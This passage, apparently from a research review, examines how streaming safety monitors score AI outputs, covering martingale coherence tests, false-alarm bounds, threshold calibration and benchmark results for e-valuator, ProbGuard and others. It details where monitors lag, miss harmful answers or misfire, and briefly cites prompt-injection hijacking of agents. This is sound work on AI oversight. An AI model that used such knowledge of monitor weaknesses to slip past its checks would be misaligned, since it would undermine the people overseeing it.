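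The ratio also suggests whether a forecaster gives new signals too much or too little weight. In a simulation with repeated signals of equal strength, giving each signal 25% too much weight raised the ratio to 1.27, and giving it 25% too little lowered it to 0.73. With 100 sequences, the movement test detected a 20% overweighting 62% of the time, compared with 14% for a test of whether one revision predicts the next. But the movement test hardly ever detected a starting forecast of 0.6 that should have been 0.5, while a simple check that revisions average zero detected it 52% of the time. The movement test also can't detect errors in revisions from 0.5, where 2p − 1 is zero, so a forecast that always moved from 50% to 75% would pass.

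Small random errors can dominate the result when a monitor scores every token. Independent noise with variance σ² adds 2σ² of excess movement per step. Over 500 tokens, noise with a standard deviation of one percentage point adds 0.10, more than the 0.09 expected from a forecast that starts at 10%. Over 25 sentences, the same noise adds only 0.005, so an evaluator can check whether noise is responsible by repeating the test with one score per sentence. Estimating risk from fresh rollouts at each prefix adds excess movement too, about 0.02 per step with 16 rollouts at a true risk of 20%.

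Squared changes are also an insensitive measure for rare harms. A score that alternates between 1% and 3% for ten steps has a movement of only 0.004, less than half its initial uncertainty of 0.0099. The identity still holds if Shannon entropy replaces p(1 − p) and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, replaces the squared change. These measures give more weight to changes in small probabilities, so the movement in this example becomes twice the initial uncertainty.

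### Testing without labels

The total of 0.09 includes the final step from the last forecast to the outcome, which requires a label. Movement up to the last forecast should still equal, on average, the fall in uncertainty over the same steps, and checking this requires no labels. The table applies the check with and without the final step to the chunk example, with ten chunks per answer. The first two monitors start from 0.10 before reading anything.

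| Monitor | Movement, no labels | Fall in uncertainty, no labels | Movement, with outcome | Fall in uncertainty, with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers every chunk | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Reads the latest chunk | 0.326 | 0.023 | 0.394 | 0.09 |
| Always outputs 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Always outputs 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.09 |

The test without labels detects the monitor that reads only the latest chunk, but any constant forecast passes it, even 0.90 when only 10% of answers are harmful. Adding the outcomes reveals that error. A constant forecast of 0.10 passes both versions because it is calibrated. The test without labels can therefore show that a monitor is faulty, but passing it is no evidence that the monitor can predict harm.

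When outputs differ in length, averaging only those still running can make a calibrated monitor's forecasts appear to rise predictably. In the earlier example with 600 short refusals, the correct average forecast among the outputs still running rises from 10% to 25% when the refusals end. The rise disappears if the evaluator also counts the monitor's score for each finished refusal, which should be close to zero.

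*Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (Foster and Stine, 2021) extends the idea to forecasts of a quantity, such as a severity score from 0 to 10. A *threshold martingale* is the sequence of probabilities that the final value will fall below a fixed threshold. If that probability starts at π, the squared changes should sum to π(1 − π) on average. A larger average means the forecasts are too volatile, and a plot of the running sum shows where in the text the information arrives. Foster and Stine also regress each change on earlier forecasts. All the coefficients should be zero, and nonzero ones can reveal predictable reversals or delayed reactions.

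They tested two simple models on 1,161 basketball games. The forecasts started at 0.5, so their total movement should have averaged 0.25. It averaged 0.437 for a model that gave a five-point lead the same weight early and late in the game, and 0.377 for one that let the weight change over the game. They then applied a "martingale filter", which splits each forecast into the contributions of successive pieces of news and gives each piece a fixed weight equal to its average weight in all the later forecasts. The filter reduced the movement to 0.253 and slightly reduced the mean squared error, from 0.1598 to 0.1589. Their version requires every game to have the same length, so it would need changes to work on AI outputs, which vary in length.

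Wilkinson and Ferro's test covers the whole forecast distribution at once. A *measure-valued martingale* is a sequence of distributions in which the probability of every event is a martingale. To test for one, the analyst treats each forecast as a prediction of the next. For a yes-or-no outcome, the steps are as follows:

1. Draw a synthetic outcome using the next forecast as the probability of harm. If the next forecast is 0.30, the draw is "harmful" 30% of the time.
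2. Convert the draw into a number between 0 and 1 using the current forecast. If that forecast is 0.20, a harmless draw becomes a random number between 0 and 0.8, and a harmful draw becomes one between 0.8 and 1.
3. Check whether the numbers from all the steps are uniform and independent, as they must be if the forecasts are coherent.

For the monitor that reads only the latest chunk, 6.7% of these numbers would be above 0.975, when only 2.5% should be. This method needs no assumptions about the size or spread of the revisions, but it tests only neighboring forecasts. Wilkinson and Ferro construct an incoherent sequence of three forecasts that passes this test and fails only when the first forecast is compared directly with the third. An evaluator should therefore repeat the test at several spacings.

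They also stress that the test mainly measures internal consistency. Testing coherent forecasts of one event against the outcome of an unrelated event changes only the last number in each sequence, which is the outcome itself, so a monitor that had learned to forecast profanity instead of harm would probably pass.

Label-free checks can also compare several forecasts made at the same time. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked language models for the probabilities of logically related events in stock returns. They calculated the largest profit that someone betting against those probabilities could guarantee, which is zero if the probabilities are consistent. They found substantial inconsistency, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. A similar check would work for a monitor that forecasts harm within the next 200 tokens and harm by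 the end of the output. If the judge labels an output harmful whenever any passage is harmful, the first probability should never exceed the second.

### Why most forecasts of rare harm fall

A monitor's forecasts can fall steadily in nine outputs out of ten even if it didn't start too high. Lewis's *Rational predictions often update predictably* explains why. A martingale requires only that the next forecast equal the current one on average, so frequent small falls can balance rare large jumps.

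Suppose an answer has ten sections and a 10% risk of harm, and each section is equally likely to introduce the harm if none has appeared yet. The chance per section is then about 1.05%. After one harmless section the correct forecast is 9.0%, after five it is 5.1%, and after nine it is 1.05%. In 90% of answers the forecast only falls. In the rest it falls until the harmful section and then jumps to 100%. The jumps offset the falls, so the average revision is zero at every step.

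Nearly all the movement comes from the jumps. A harmless answer has a total movement of about 0.001 and a harmful one about 0.89, which gives the required average of 0.09. A test set without harmful outputs would make even a perfect monitor appear to move too little. Such a test set can easily occur by chance, since 1,000 outputs at a base rate of 0.1% have a 37% chance of including no harmful ones.

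Some monitors revise their forecasts too slowly, but the direction of their revisions is poor evidence of this. Lewis suggests checking whether forecasts become more underconfident with each revision. A monitor is reacting too slowly if its first forecasts are calibrated but its later ones stay too close to the base rate.

### Smoothing and waiting for a second flag

A developer may smooth a jumpy score by averaging each new forecast equally with the previous smoothed score. If the monitor's forecasts were already coherent, smoothing makes changes in the score predictable. Suppose the correct forecast and the smoothed score are both 0.10, and the correct forecast then jumps to 0.50. The smoothed score rises to 0.30, and its next two values will average 0.40 and 0.45. If no new evidence arrives, the squared changes in the smoothed score add up to about 0.053, instead of 0.16 for the correct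 forecast. Wilkinson and Ferro use the same rule as an example of a forecaster who is reluctant to change too much at once, and show that it breaks auto-calibration. Smoothing can still reduce the error of a noisy monitor, but its output then lags behind the evidence.

Another way to deal with jumpy scores is to act only on flags that persist. In their streaming tests, Kavumba and colleagues count a response as unsafe only if it triggers under a "debounced" rule, meaning one that ignores brief signals. A simple version waits for two consecutive flags. Debouncing does not change the forecasts, so it does not affect their coherence.

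Whether the second flag adds information depends on coherence. In the chunk example, a single score of 0.40 from the monitor without memory means a 40% risk, but two in a row mean an 80% risk. Waiting for the second flag partly makes up for the missing memory. If the monitor is auto-calibrated, its latest forecast already reflects the earlier ones, so two scores above the threshold indicate no more risk than the second score alone. Waiting still lets the operator see more text before acting, but it delays the stop.

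### Do language models' own beliefs pass?

Researchers have also applied the martingale property to the beliefs that language models express as they reason. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines it for a model's successive answers to one question and notes that, if it holds, the model's probabilities must eventually settle. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured how far models depart from it. They fitted the regression

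change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × prior belief + error

and called the estimate of β₁ the Martingale Score. It should be zero for a martingale. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall relative to the average change, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*.

The experiments covered six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The models answered forecasting questions, debated opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and predicted whether a machine learning conference would accept a paper. They were given no special instructions, prompted to think critically, or prompted to stick to their initial view. GPT-4o read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1.

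With chain-of-thought reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive scores. The average was 0.037 for forecasting questions, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. A score of 0.103 means that if one belief starts 10 percentage points above another, the gap grows by about one point per reasoning step. The prompts made little difference on average. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions instead, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

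Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings are unlikely to explain the positive scores. If the judge happens to rate a prior belief too high, its next rating will tend to be lower, which pushes the score down. A systematic error is harder to rule out. If models hedge in their opening sentences and state the same view more firmly later, the score will be positive without any entrenchment. On forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores, which favors He and colleagues' interpretation that the initial views are entrenched. They found no such link for paper decisions, and suggest that noise in the acceptance decisions may explain this.

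The regression is easy to apply to an external monitor, whose numerical forecasts need no judge to interpret them. For the monitor that reads only the latest chunk, β₁ would be −0.75, because high forecasts fall and low ones rise. An evaluator should also check β₀, which the Martingale Score leaves out. If every forecast rose by five percentage points at each step, β₁ would be zero and only β₀ would show the drift.

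The finding of entrenchment by He et al. doesn't carry over to monitors, because it concerns what models say they believe, while a monitor forecasts what a model will write. Even if a model becomes steadily more convinced of its first idea for no good reason, the conditional risk of its output is still a martingale, because the current risk already includes the probability that the model will become entrenched this way. A monitor that had learned this habit would raise its forecast as soon as a dangerous idea appeared, before the model became convinced of it.

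## When should a rising forecast trigger an alarm?

A monitor that can stop an answer usually does so the first time its score reaches a set threshold. A harmless answer therefore causes a false alarm if its highest score reaches the threshold, and each extra check is another chance for that to happen. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if each check of harmless text has a 5% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, 23% of harmless outputs will trigger at least one false alarm in five checks, 40% in ten and 64% in twenty. Successive scores for one answer are rarely independent, because the prefixes share most of their text. The true rate then lies between the rate for one check and the sum of the rates for all checks, which is too wide a range to be useful.

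### How high can a harmless answer's forecast climb?

If forecasts are calibrated and the monitor revises them coherently, a limit on false alarms holds however many times the monitor checks the output. *The Blown Lead Paradox* (Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) derives this limit for sports teams that had a high probability of winning and then lost. The same derivation works for answers that had a high forecast of harm and then turned out harmless.

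In a hypothetical set of 10,000 answers, 100 end in harm and every forecast starts at 1%. We follow each answer until its forecast first reaches 50%, or to its end if that never happens. The forecasts are a martingale, so their average at these stopping points is still 1%, and they add up to 100. Each answer that reached 50% contributes at least 0.5 to that sum, so at most 200 answers can have reached it. These include all 100 harmful answers, because their forecasts end at 100%. Therefore, at most 100 of the 9,900 harmless answers, or 1.0%, can have reached 50%.

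With a base rate of p₀ and a threshold of x, the same argument gives

share of harmless answers whose forecast ever reaches x ≤ [p₀/(1 − p₀)] × [(1 − x)/x].

| Base rate | Limit for a 10% threshold | Limit for a 50% threshold | Limit for a 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 0.90% | 0.10% | 0.011% |

With a 90% threshold, at most 10% of alarms should be wrong. This differs from the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless answers that trigger an alarm and is far below 10% when harm is rare.

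The limit holds only if the monitor's revisions are coherent, which calibration at each position doesn't guarantee. In the earlier example with ten chunks per answer and a 10% base rate, the limit for a 40% threshold is 16.7% of harmless answers. The forecast reaches 40% at some point in 15.4% of harmless answers for the monitor that uses every chunk so far, and in 76% for the monitor that uses only the latest chunk. Both monitors are calibrated after every chunk, and both catch more than 99% of the harmful answers at this threshold.

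The limit is exact only if forecasts move smoothly through the threshold. Real forecasts jump, so some overshoot the threshold and others reach it only when the outcome is known. Both effects reduce the number of harmless answers that reach the threshold. In the extreme case of the ten-section answer where harm appears without warning, the forecast starts at 10% and falls after every harmless section. No harmless answer reaches 50%, although the limit allows 11% of them to. Exceeding the limit is therefore evidence of a fault, but staying below it proves little, because a monitor that always outputs the base rate would also stay below it.

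### Testing forecasts at the first crossing

A related test uses only the answers that trigger an alarm. If the alarm threshold is x, at least a share x of the answers whose forecast reaches it before the end should turn out harmful. More precisely, the average forecast when these answers reach the threshold should equal the share of them that end in harm. An evaluator needs labels only for these answers, provided the monitor let them finish. In the chunk example, 42% of the answers that reach a 40% threshold are harmful if the monitor uses every chunk so far, but only 13% are if it uses just the latest one.

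Pipping-Gamón and Wyner applied this test to ESPN's live win probabilities for 1,848 professional football games and 8,276 professional basketball games from the 2018 to 2024 seasons. For teams whose win probability reached a threshold, they compared how often the teams lost with how often the forecasts implied they would lose when they first reached it.

| Sport and threshold | Actual losses | Implied losses | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) |
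|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball, 90% | 12.5% | 8.8% | 3.7 (2.7 to 4.7) |
| Basketball, 95% | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |
| Basketball, 99% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.5 (0.1 to 0.9) |
| Football, 90% | 8.5% | 7.6% | 0.9 (−0.9 to 2.8) |
| Football, 95% | 4.6% | 3.3% | 1.3 (−0.2 to 2.9) |
| Football, 99% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 1.1 (0.2 to 2.2) |

Basketball teams whose forecast chance of winning reached 95% lost about one and a half times as often as the forecasts implied. Football teams also lost more often than forecast, but there were less than a quarter as many football games, so only the gap at 99% is clearly different from zero.

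They also tested the peak probabilities. If neither team starts above a win probability of x, the eventual loser should reach x in at most 1/x − 1 of games. This limit comes from adding the cases in which each team loses. For x = 90%, it is one game in nine. After adjusting for each game's starting probability, 6.3% of basketball games had peaks in the range that should contain the most extreme 5%, an excess of 1.3 percentage points (interval 0.4 to 2.3). In football the figure was 4.5%, and the overall test found no departure from the benchmark.

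ESPN's basketball forecasts had looked much better when Yeh and colleagues checked them at fixed times. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner ran a similar check on their own data and found clear errors in 2 of 196 combinations of time and forecast for basketball, compared with 8 of 197 for football. Nearly all the errors came late in games, at forecasts close to 0 or 1. Basketball therefore did better than football in this check, even though it did worse in the peak test. One possible reason is that small random errors cancel out at a fixed time but not at a first crossing, because an upward error makes a crossing more likely. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner don't identify the cause, but they say the forecasting model, the information it uses and the way ESPN publishes the numbers could all contribute.

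An AI monitor that stops answers also acts the first time its forecast crosses the alarm threshold, so this test is closer to its actual use than a reliability diagram at token 200.

### The same limit from a likelihood ratio

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, approach the problem as a hypothesis test. Their system watches AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps, often with tools. A second model scores each step, and e-valuator raises an alarm if the scores suggest that the final answer will be wrong. For harmful outputs, the corresponding statistic would be

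M = P(scores so far | harmful) / P(scores so far | harmless).

By Bayes' rule, M equals the current odds of harm divided by the starting odds. At a 1% base rate, the starting odds are 1 to 99. If the forecast rises to 50%, the current odds are 1 to 1, so M is 99.

Among harmless answers, M is a martingale that starts at 1. Each new score multiplies M by the score's probability under harm divided by its probability under harmlessness. Averaging this factor over harmless answers weights each possible score by its probability under harmlessness, which cancels the denominator and leaves the probabilities under harm, which sum to 1. By *Ville's inequality*, a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. A gambler who brings $1 to a fair game, for example, has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever holding $99. Likewise, at most 1/99, or 1.0%, of harmless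 answers ever reach M = 99. Writing M in terms of x and p₀ turns 1/M into the limit derived above.

A threshold on M has the advantage over a threshold on the forecast that it doesn't depend on the base rate. Suppose the base rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the harmful and harmless answers themselves look the same as before. An alarm at M = 99 still goes off for at most 1.0% of harmless answers, although the forecast at that point is now 9% instead of 50%. Among all statistics with this kind of guarantee, M is also the one whose logarithm grows fastest on average when the answer is harmful.

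The true probabilities in the ratio are unknown, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio by training a separate logistic regression for each step. Errors in these estimates break the guarantee. When they set the threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality, the false alarm rate exceeded the target on four of their six datasets.

### Setting a threshold from harmless outputs

Few monitors have forecasts good enough for these limits, but an operator can set a threshold without them by measuring false alarms directly:

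1. Run the monitor on n harmless outputs that played no part in its training.
2. Record the highest score that each output receives at any position.
3. Choose a threshold that only a few of these maximum scores exceed, and use it at every position.

The maximum already accounts for checking the scores repeatedly, so no further correction is needed. The scores don't have to be probabilities. Sadhuka and colleagues prove that the method works for any function of the scores so far, including an inaccurate estimate of M. For example, an operator who waits for two consecutive flags can use the lower of the last two scores as the score and calibrate its maximum.

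Setting a separate threshold for each position doesn't work as well. Suppose that at every position, exactly 1% of harmless outputs exceed that position's threshold. If these are not always the same outputs, more than 1% will exceed a threshold somewhere. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026), a paper about detecting AI-generated video, proves this even for a score that can only rise. Such a score can cross a low early threshold and still finish below a higher final one.

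How many of the n maximum scores may exceed the threshold depends on the guarantee the operator wants. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare two. The weaker one, *conformal risk control*, uses the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where k is the number of harmless outputs that would trigger an alarm and α is the target false alarm rate. With 1,000 harmless outputs and a 1% target, k can be at most 9. The false alarm rate then stays at or below 1% on average over all the samples the operator might have drawn.

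Conformal risk control can set a threshold for a 1% false alarm rate with as few as 99 harmless outputs, by using the highest score among them. This meets the target on average across samples of 99, but the true false alarm rate would be above 1% in 37% of samples and above 2% in 14%.

The *high-probability* version lets the operator limit this risk. The true false alarm rate is at most α in all but a share δ of samples. With 1,000 harmless outputs, a 1% target and δ = 5%, k can be at most 4, because seeing so few alarms would be unlikely if the true rate were above 1%. Even k = 0 is convincing only if the sample is large enough. A monitor with a false alarm rate of α has a (1 − α)ⁿ chance of raising no alarms on n harmless outputs, and this chance must be no greater than δ. The minimum sample is therefore

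n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

To guarantee with 95% confidence that a threshold's false alarm rate is at most 5%, you need a sample of at least 59 harmless outputs. A limit of 1% requires 299, and 0.1% requires 2,995. With a smaller sample, only a threshold that never triggers an alarm has this guarantee.

These minimums refer to independent outputs from the population that the monitor will be used on. Ten answers to one prompt don't count as ten independent outputs, and the guarantee no longer holds if the users or the model change after deployment.

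The same procedure can limit missed harm if the operator calibrates on harmful outputs instead. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) does this for attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. It sets the threshold so that the monitor halts at least a specified share of attacks before the user sees a harmful response. This guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, because a monitor that halted every conversation at the start would satisfy it. One threshold can keep both error rates low only if the scores separate harmful outputs from harmless ones well enough.

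### A single threshold or a sequential test?

Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three sets of general or medical questions (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). They used 20% of each dataset for calibration, half of it to estimate M and half to set the threshold. A false alarm here means flagging an attempt that would have ended in a correct answer, and *power* is the share of failing attempts that the method flags at any step.

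E-valuator kept the false alarm rate at or below the target on all six datasets. The results on HotpotQA at a target of 40% illustrate the contribution of each part:

| Method | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, alarm if the chance of success falls below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated M, threshold from the variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated M, threshold from held-out successes (e-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
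| Raw score, threshold from held-out successes | 12% | 36% |

E-valuator also stopped failing attempts sooner. On MATH, with a target of 30%, these attempts ran for an average of 5.5 steps, compared with at least 6.8 under every other method. Early stopping saves computation but also ends some attempts that would have succeeded. On MATH, e-valuator used 84% of the original tokens and reached 49% accuracy, compared with 57% accuracy when every attempt ran to the end. The raw, recalibrated and separately thresholded scores needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach similar accuracy.

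Schirmer and colleagues judged the simple threshold more favorably. They gave e-valuator and single-threshold monitors the same scores and calibration data in three settings. The first was MATH, with answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and a small Mistral model, which solved 26%. The second was FineHarm, Li and colleagues' dataset of harmful and harmless responses, scored by their own monitor. The third was a set of *red-teaming* conversations, in which people try to provoke harmful responses, scored by the safety classifier Llama Guard.

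| Setting | Higher power | Earlier alarms among detected cases |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Similar with high-probability control | Single threshold |
| FineHarm | Single threshold | Single threshold |
| Red-teaming conversations | Sequential test | Single threshold |

Every method kept false alarms within the target except the version of e-valuator that relies on Ville's inequality, which exceeded targets of 5% and 10% on the Mistral model's answers. On MATH, the single-threshold monitors raised their correct alarms about halfway through the answer, much earlier than e-valuator did. On FineHarm, they caught nearly all harmful responses. On the red-teaming conversations, every method had power below 80%, which Schirmer and colleagues attribute to Llama Guard's weaker scores.

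Part of the disagreement over speed could come from how the two papers measure it. Schirmer and colleagues average the delay over detected cases only, so a method that catches difficult cases late can score worse than one that misses them. Suppose monitor A catches 50 of 100 harmful outputs, each after 40% of the text, and monitor B catches the same 50 at the same point, plus 30 more after 90% of the text. B's average delay is 59% and A's is 40%, although B is never later than A on any output. If each missed output counts as a delay of 100%, B has the better average, 67% against 70%. Sadhuka and colleagues report the average number of steps that failing attempts ran. If undetected failures count at their full length, as the name "average run length" suggests, catching more failures improves a method's score on this measure too.

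The scores also differed in strength. Sadhuka and colleagues used weak scores, with AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.70. Schirmer and colleagues used a newer scoring model on MATH, and with a target near 30% their monitors caught more than 90% of the Mistral model's wrong answers. Combining several weak scores can add a lot of information, but there is less to gain when a score is strong and already draws on the whole prefix. The red-teaming result fits this explanation, since the sequential test had the highest power there and Llama Guard was the weakest scorer of harm. However, another experiment by Schirmer and colleagues gives the explanation little support. They kept the Mistral model's MATH answers but replaced the scoring model with a weaker signal, the lowest probability that the Mistral model gave to any token in each step. With the same target, power fell from more than 90% to around 50% for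 both single thresholds and sequential tests.

A third difference is that the single-threshold method was far stricter than necessary in the HotpotQA experiment, with a false alarm rate of only 12% when up to 40% was allowed. Tied scores may be the reason. The scoring model wrote its probabilities as text, and models that do this often repeat a few round numbers. If many successful attempts share the same worst score, no threshold can flag only some of them. E-valuator combines the scores from several steps, which breaks most ties.

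E-valuator also needs enough training data at every step to estimate M. This is manageable for agents that take ten steps, but harder for a monitor that scores hundreds of tokens, where few outputs are long enough to reach the last positions. Schirmer and colleagues' approach needs no such estimates, but they acknowledge that a single threshold ignores any tendency of the scores to rise or fall with position. The single threshold is the sensible first choice for a monitor with strong scores, and the sequential test may be worth trying if the scores are weak or have many ties.

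### Why a good ranking can give poor alarms

AUROC averages a monitor's detection rate over all false alarm rates, but an operator uses only one, usually a low one. Gao examined this problem for classifiers that read a model's internal activations. One experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether instructions hidden in a tool's output can hijack an agent. Gao grouped the attempts into cases, each with ten attempts at the same task. One classifier had an AUROC of 0.922 for single attempts, but at the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained a successful attack.

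Some of this gap comes from switching from single attempts to cases, because each case has ten chances for a false alarm. The thresholds also carried over poorly to the test cases, where three other monitors set for a 10% false alarm rate had rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. Gao calculates that chance would produce a rate of 18.7% or more only about once in 600 tests, so the calibration cases probably differed from the test cases. The evidence comes from one small model, and the 38 positive cases fell just short of the minimum of 40 Gao set in advance.

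On a second benchmark, the classifier's AUROC was 0.874, but Gao had only 23 independent harmless units for calibration, and even a 10% false alarm rate requires at least 29. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm. Its false alarm rate was zero because there was too little calibration data, not because it was accurate.

Activations helped in Gao's other two settings, where combining them with text features gave AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. With the alarm threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, adding activations raised the share of positive cases detected from 38% to 64% in the first setting and from 61% to 72% in the second. In one of these settings, Gao also trained a classifier to rank well at false alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but with the threshold set for a 10% false alarm rate, its detection rate rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. The gain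 may not be reliable, because Gao had already seen the test results, and a version trained for the 5% threshold detected fewer cases than before.

An alarm can also be correct but too late to be useful. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that forecasts whether an agent's run will fail. At a nominal false alarm rate of 10%, the monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. Two simpler monitors caught 81% or more on three of the four benchmarks, but their alarms tended to come just before the run ended. Training PrefixGuard to look further ahead produced earlier alarms, but it caught fewer failures on some benchmarks.

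*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured how many tokens it took to detect that a model had started to make things up, using 2,700 responses in which people had marked the unsupported passages. In the responses they caught, which were less than a third, the best detectors raised the alarm 11 to 13 tokens after such a passage began. When each miss is counted as a delay of all the remaining tokens, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

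This experiment allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens, which is lenient because the responses averaged about 120 tokens. If false alarms were independent across tokens, about 70% of accurate responses would trigger at least one. The detectors would catch even less if false alarms were limited to 1% of accurate responses.

Itkin's results also bear on the choice between a single threshold and a sequential test. A linear classifier that scored each token separately took 31 tokens to raise the alarm in the cases it caught. A nonlinear classifier that also scored tokens separately took 18. Adding up the nonlinear classifier's evidence over successive tokens reduced the delay to 13, and a recurrent network that also accumulated evidence took between 11 and 12. About two-thirds of the total reduction in delay came from better scores for individual tokens.

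### When waiting is worth the delay

A short delay can be reasonable before any harm has appeared, because the next few tokens may show whether the answer is dangerous. If the monitor had to decide immediately, with the earlier losses of 100 units for a missed harm and 5 for a needless stop, stopping would be better whenever the risk exceeded 4.8%. The opening about the locked car has a risk of 20%, so the monitor would stop it under this rule, with an expected loss of 5 × 0.8 = 4 units.

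After one more token, however, the risk will be either 2%, with a probability of 70%, or 62%, with a probability of 30%. The operator can then let the answer continue in the first case, with an expected loss of 2 units, or stop it in the second, with an expected loss of 1.9. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 1.97 units, less than half the loss from stopping immediately.

This calculation assumes that the extra token does no damage. Once dangerous instructions are appearing on the user's screen, every further token adds to the harm. A buffer makes waiting safer because the monitor can read ahead before the user sees the text. In general, the operator should compare the loss from stopping now with the expected loss from waiting and then choosing well. That requires a forecast of how much the risk is likely to change, as well as its current level. For example, an opening whose risk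 will stay at 20% has the same current score as one whose risk is about to move from 20% to either 2% or 62%.

### Calibrated thresholds and calibrated probabilities

In papers on monitors, "calibration" can mean either choosing a threshold that keeps an error rate below a target or making scores match observed frequencies. A monitor can be calibrated in one sense but not the other.

A threshold can be well calibrated even if the scores are not. E-valuator met its false alarm targets with scoring models whose expected calibration errors ranged from 0.021 to 0.184.

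Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which a calibrated model causes too many false alarms even though it checks each attempt only once. The model predicts a 0.5% chance of success for 99% of attempts and a 50% chance for the other 1%. An operator who wants false alarms for at most 1% of the attempts that would succeed might stop every attempt with a predicted chance below 1%. But about half of all successes come from the group with a predicted chance of 0.5%. The rule would stop that whole group, so its false alarm rate would be about 50%. In their experiments, recalibrating the raw scores with isotonic regression didn't keep false alarms below the target either.

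Calibrated and coherently revised forecasts limit false alarms, but an operator must also know the base rate to use that limit.

A threshold can guarantee a monitor's false alarm rate, but the share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common harmful answers are. Suppose a monitor has a false alarm rate of 1% and catches 80% of harmful answers. If 10% of answers are harmful, 90% of its alarms are correct. If only 0.1% are harmful, 7% of its alarms are correct. After an alarm, an operator might reasonably stop the answer in the first case but only send it for another check in the second.

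The threshold can be set using only harmless outputs, but estimating how often alarms are correct also requires harmful outputs, in realistic proportions. In 100,000 ordinary answers, of which 0.1% are harmful, this monitor would raise about 1,080 alarms, and 80 of them (7%) would be correct. Labeling those 1,080 answers would give an estimate of that percentage with a standard error of less than one percentage point.

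## How well calibrated are existing streaming monitors?

Most published tests of streaming monitors measure how many harmful answers a monitor stops, how early it stops them, and how many harmless answers it stops by mistake. A monitor can do well on all of these even if its scores are far from the true probabilities of harm. The most direct evidence on calibration comes from ProbGuard, a monitor that Huang and colleagues presented in August 2026.

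### How ProbGuard makes a forecast

At each step, ProbGuard takes the 50 tokens that the monitored model considers most likely and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. It represents each candidate by an *embedding*, a list of numbers that stands for a piece of text inside a language model. Because models divide text into tokens differently, ProbGuard converts each candidate to plain text, divides it by its own rules and averages the embeddings of the pieces. It then averages the 50 candidates' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. After ten tokens, a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B turns the prompt and the ten averages into one number between 0 and 1.

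The training target is D, the share of 16 rollouts that the judge labels harmful. For a forecast p, the loss is

−[D ln p + (1 − D) ln(1 − p)].

This equals the average log score of p over the 16 outcomes, so the best forecast is the true risk.

According to the paper's formulas, ProbGuard's forecasts are limited because it receives the probabilities from which the model drew each token, but not the token itself. In the locked-car example, the latest average is the same mixture of 70% "If" and 30% "First" whichever word the model wrote, although the risk is 2% after "If" and 62% after "First". The best forecast from these inputs is still 20%. The next step's probabilities depend on the chosen word and should reveal it, so the forecast would lag the text by about one token.

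### The test after ten tokens

Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard on 3,000 harmful prompts from three collections: PKU-SafeRLHF (PKU), WildGuard and S-Eval. They tested it on 1,000 other prompts from each, with Qwen3-8B, Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B writing the answers. The 13 baselines were two methods that ask a language model for its confidence, six guard models (classifiers that judge prompts or complete answers), three classifiers that use activations, and two streaming monitors (Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor of Li and colleagues).

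The table gives the Brier score and then the ECE for two of the three prompt collections. As before, the Brier scores are computed against 16 rollouts, not single outcomes.

| Model and prompts | ProbGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, PKU | 0.0141 / 0.0249 | 0.1151 / 0.0979 | 0.1747 / 0.1619 |
| Qwen3-8B, S-Eval | 0.0563 / 0.0539 | 0.2538 / 0.2415 | 0.2526 / 0.2136 |
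| Llama3-8B, PKU | 0.0227 / 0.0275 | 0.1919 / 0.1802 | 0.2014 / 0.1588 |
| Llama3-8B, S-Eval | 0.0690 / 0.0989 | 0.3162 / 0.3179 | 0.2699 / 0.2238 |
| Gemma2-9B, PKU | 0.0043 / 0.0070 | 0.0101 / 0.0088 | 0.0186 / 0.0335 |
| Gemma2-9B, S-Eval | 0.0272 / 0.0347 | 0.0697 / 0.0600 | 0.1017 / 0.0858 |

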